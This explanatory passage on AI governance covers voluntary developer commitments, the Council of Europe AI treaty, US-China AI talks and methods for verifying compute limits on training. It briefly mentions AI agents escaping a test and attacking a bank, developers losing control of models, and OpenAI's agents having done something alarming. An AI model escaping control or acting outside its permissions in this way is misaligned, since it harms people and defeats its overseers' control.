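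The leading developer also has a commercial reason to want everyone bound, because a slowdown that applies to all developers keeps it ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei agrees at least that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

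### Other reasons for the autumn's promises

Reciprocity cannot explain why developers made so many promises in the autumn of 2026, because they were competing just as hard a year earlier.

The summer's security incidents explain the timing better. Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons and says every developer should act as if it had happened to them. Nuclear companies drew the same lesson from Three Mile Island. OpenAI began its trial with METR and Redwood within days of discovering what its agents had done. But the incidents do not explain the form of the promises, because a company frightened only by its own agents would restrain them whatever its rivals did and would not need to ask for limits on everyone.

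California sued OpenAI two months after the September promises, so the lawsuit can't explain them. It also probably didn't lead to the agreements OpenAI announced that same week, since negotiating four sets of terms takes longer than a few days, although OpenAI may have expected the suit.

The lawsuit could strengthen or weaken later agreements. A developer accused of losing control of its models benefits if it can show that independent experts have examined them. But the state's lawyers may be able to obtain what those experts wrote, which gives the developer a reason to ask them to write less.

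Planned share sales may also have contributed. Outlook India notes that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to American regulators by the time of Amodei's first essay, and some commentators dismissed the essay as marketing. Investors have reason to value a company that seems less likely to cause a disaster. But telling them that the whole industry needs to slow down could also put them off buying shares in one of its fastest-growing companies. Anthropic also announced its six-week delay after the shares had started trading, too late to help the initial sale. It still has shareholders to please, but OpenAI made the same promise about evaluators without listing its shares that autumn.

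The most plausible rival explanation, at least for the White House accord, is that companies wanted to avoid stricter laws. Crowell & Moring describe it as a turn towards "self-policing" amid mounting calls for regulation. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine models before release, but the accord leaves the checking to the companies and the auditors they choose. Meta could support this without accepting anything like the European code, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a significant positive step".

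This explanation fits Anthropic less well, because the company has kept asking for a law with stronger enforcement than the accord. If it had wanted only to prevent regulation, it could have stopped asking once the White House endorsed voluntary controls.

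## What governments have promised one another about AI

A law can bind every AI developer in one country, but binding those in another takes an agreement between governments. By December 2026, the two main attempts at such an agreement were a treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024 and a looser arrangement between the United States and China.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated the treaty over two years with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. It is legally binding, and its main duties are broad:

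- Governments must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- They must assess the risks of AI systems and act on them, doing more where harm is likelier or more serious.
- They must protect elections and let people take part in public debate, as the Greek site Newsbeast notes.
- People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must have a way to complain.

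Companies that work for a public authority have to meet the same standards. For all other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's rules directly or take "other appropriate measures" with the same purpose. It announces its choice in a declaration, which it can change at any time. So a state cannot ignore private companies altogether, but it has a lot of freedom over what to require of them.

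The treaty leaves out much of what worries people about powerful AI. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although their other human rights obligations still hold. It also mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model, and perhaps use it in military work, largely outside the treaty's scope.

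The treaty has no court, and parties settle disputes by negotiation. They report to a conference of all the parties, with the first report due within two years of joining. Each party must have its own domestic body to oversee compliance, and any party can leave with about three months' notice. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the obligation is binding but imprecise, and states have delegated almost no authority.

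The signatories include Britain, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and the European Union. Ukraine has signed too, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The treaty takes effect only after five parties ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It does not seem to have reached that number by early December 2026. The European Parliament approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the EU's member governments then had to give final approval. When North Macedonia signed, it still planned to study how its laws would have to change, Meta.mk reported.

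### Did established democracies avoid enforcement again?

In 1950 most established democracies wanted the Strasbourg court to be optional, and new democracies wanted it to be compulsory. In the AI treaty negotiations, some established democracies again wanted an optional commitment. The United States, with support from Britain, Canada and Israel, reportedly wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to include companies. The push to include private companies came from the European Commission rather than from new democracies, and the declarations were the compromise.

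However, the dispute did not divide old democracies from new ones, since the Commission represented both. The Commission also had its own reason to want companies covered, because the EU was about to adopt its AI Act and a treaty with similar rules would add little to what EU members were already going to do. The United States had most of the leading AI companies and no comparable federal law. Commercial interests explain these positions at least as well as the age of each democracy does.

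New democracies do not seem to have pressed for a court. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the flexibility the treaty gives states. New democracies may have seen less need for a new court because Council of Europe members already have one in Strasbourg. If a government's algorithm wrongly denies someone a fair hearing, that person can take the case there under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

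The treaty would also do little to bind a future authoritarian government. A democratic government that feared such a successor would worry most about mass surveillance by the security services, and the successor would probably call that national security, which the treaty exempts. The treaty's obligations were so light that a government with little interest in restraining itself could sign. Georgia signed on the first day, four months after its government had pushed through a law against "foreign influence" that opponents compared to a Russian one.

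The United States is unlikely to ratify even this treaty under Donald Trump. Joe Biden's administration signed it in September 2024, but Trump has since declared that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports.

### What Washington and Beijing announced

China took no part in the European treaty. It held its first official talks with the United States about AI in Geneva in May 2024, for seven hours. Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024) reports that both delegations wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American export controls. The delegations reached no concrete agreement and set no date for another meeting.

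The two governments tried again in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) that the two sides agreed to set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same two measures but calls the first a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and adds that the leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term. The Chinese account uses "AI" throughout.

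The two governments promised only to talk about AI, and neither account mentions a limit on what either country may build. By contrast, the same documents include tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. This is specific reciprocity, and each government can check whether it received the cuts it was promised in return for its own.

Trump made clear that he wanted no more than this. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, however, spoke about keeping AI under human control. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up", arguing that a country in the lead has no reason to share, as quoted in CBS News'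 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. American negotiators gave a similar reason for refusing biological inspections in 2001, saying that the United States had the most to lose.

An incident channel could still be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and attack a Chinese bank. China might think the American government had ordered the attack, and a quick warning could stop it from retaliating. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 had a similar purpose and did not limit any weapons. But a channel works only if governments use it, and a government may prefer to keep quiet about an accident that makes it look careless. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also points out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

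### Shenzhen and the unwritten understanding

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave more detail on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Sharing tests can help both countries, since neither wants its own models to behave unpredictably, but it does not oblige either to hold back a model that fails.

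China's commerce ministry says the first AI dialogue between China and the United States took place within their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)), which would explain why a finance minister was in charge. The link to trade gives each government something to withhold if the other breaks a promise about AI, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could also end the AI talks.

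Such a quarrel was already under way when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on Chinese firms that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to China's account of the meeting, the two countries would cooperate more on AI.

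The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on something more specific. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in two ways. In one version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A drone that picks its own target in the middle of a battle would break the first promise but not the second.

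VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with it but much vaguer. A partial precedent came in November 2024, when the White House announced that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That affirmation covered far fewer decisions, but at least one government put it in writing.

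The word "involved" also needs a definition. An officer who approves fifty machine recommendations an hour is involved in each but may not be deciding anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machines if there are no clear limits on which decisions humans must make.

An oral understanding between two leaders does not bind their successors. Trump seems comfortable with this. He told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

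### What a limit on training would require

A binding limit on how powerful an AI model each country may train would be a much bigger step, and neither government has proposed one. If they did, each would need to know how many advanced chips the other has, what it is using them for, and whether it has hidden any.

Researchers concentrate on chips because training the most capable models takes so many of them. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ calculations for a single model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second during training, and 90 days is about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds. A country that wanted to reach the limit in 90 days would need

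10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

With cooling, these chips would use about 45 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes. A new building that draws that much power is hard to hide from satellites. But if the country split the chips between 100 sites, each would need less than half a megawatt, which is not unusual for a hospital or a large office building. Training would be slower and harder, but probably still possible.

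Checking chips that a country has declared is easier than one might expect. Say it has declared a million and is secretly using 32,000 of them to break the limit. If inspectors pick 100 chips at random and can tell what each has been doing, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − 0.968¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a kind of fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints matched it. They could do much of this without seeing the model.

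Undeclared chips are the harder problem, because random checks cannot find a chip that is not on the list. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Their central estimate was 140,000, enough for four training runs of the size in the example. China also makes its own chips, which the United States has no direct way to count. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy from Nvidia because it was trying to build up its own supply.

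| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Where large data centres are, and roughly how big | What the chips are doing, or many small sites | Little that is not already visible |
| Counting chips from the factory onwards | How many chips each owner should have | Smuggled chips, or output from a secret factory | The size of the country's stock |
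| Location checks, which time a chip's reply to a signal | That a chip is within a certain distance | What it is doing, or where a silent chip is | Roughly where the chips are |
| Records made by the chips | Whether declared work matches what they did | Anything, if someone has tampered with the chip | Little if the records stay encrypted |
| Devices attached to network cables | Whether chips exchange data as they do in large training runs | The purpose of work that resembles ordinary use | Possibly how the model is built |
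| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Much, where employees are afraid to speak | Potentially the most valuable secrets |

Each method has gaps, so most proposals combine several. The methods also depend on trust in the equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips or shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips allowed this. A government with these suspicions is unlikely to let American chips monitor its most secret work, and Americans would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Separate devices designed and inspected by both countries might be more acceptable, but they would take time to build.

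### Could such an agreement work?

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still found that states could probably verify many agreements on AI. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), identified six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development and use. One relies on security features inside chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, including whistleblowers. A state that cheated would have to defeat several of these at once. But Baker and colleagues say only that states could "eventually" verify agreements this way, because some of the technology still has to be built or properly tested.

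Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty in 2025. It would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the limit in the example, and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach that training limit. Setting the monitoring threshold this low would make hidden sites much less dangerous, but inspectors would also have to cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

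Others doubt that counting calculations is the right approach. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better methods also let developers do more with fewer chips. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, 4,000 chips could do what 32,000 do in the example. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well, as Scher and colleagues propose. Research is far harder to monitor than a data centre, because a new training method may fit on a few pages.

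AI is progressing so quickly that a government might also fear that a few months of secret training would give its rival a military advantage that no later retaliation could undo. If Trump is right that the United States leads by at least a year, a freeze would leave China behind, so China would gain less from keeping the agreement and would need closer watching.

These doubts are strongest for an agreement that must work immediately between two governments that distrust each other, and weaker for one that starts with declared data centres and adds stricter limits as monitoring improves. A government could still attempt a secret project under a gradual agreement, but the agreement could make that project smaller, slower and riskier.

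Some people would reject a limit even if inspectors could verify it perfectly. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that slowing AI down would cost lives that AI could have saved, for example through better medicine. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Another worry is that governments could misuse the monitoring, because seeing what every large data centre is doing gives them considerable power over companies and citizens. Baker and colleagues agree that verification would need safeguards against abuse.

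How much people would give up under a limit depends on where governments set it. A cap on the largest training runs would let people keep using existing models, but they would have to wait for any discoveries the next ones might make possible. Supporters of a pause think the danger justifies the delay. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, then called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but she did not say whether the United States should wait for China to agree.
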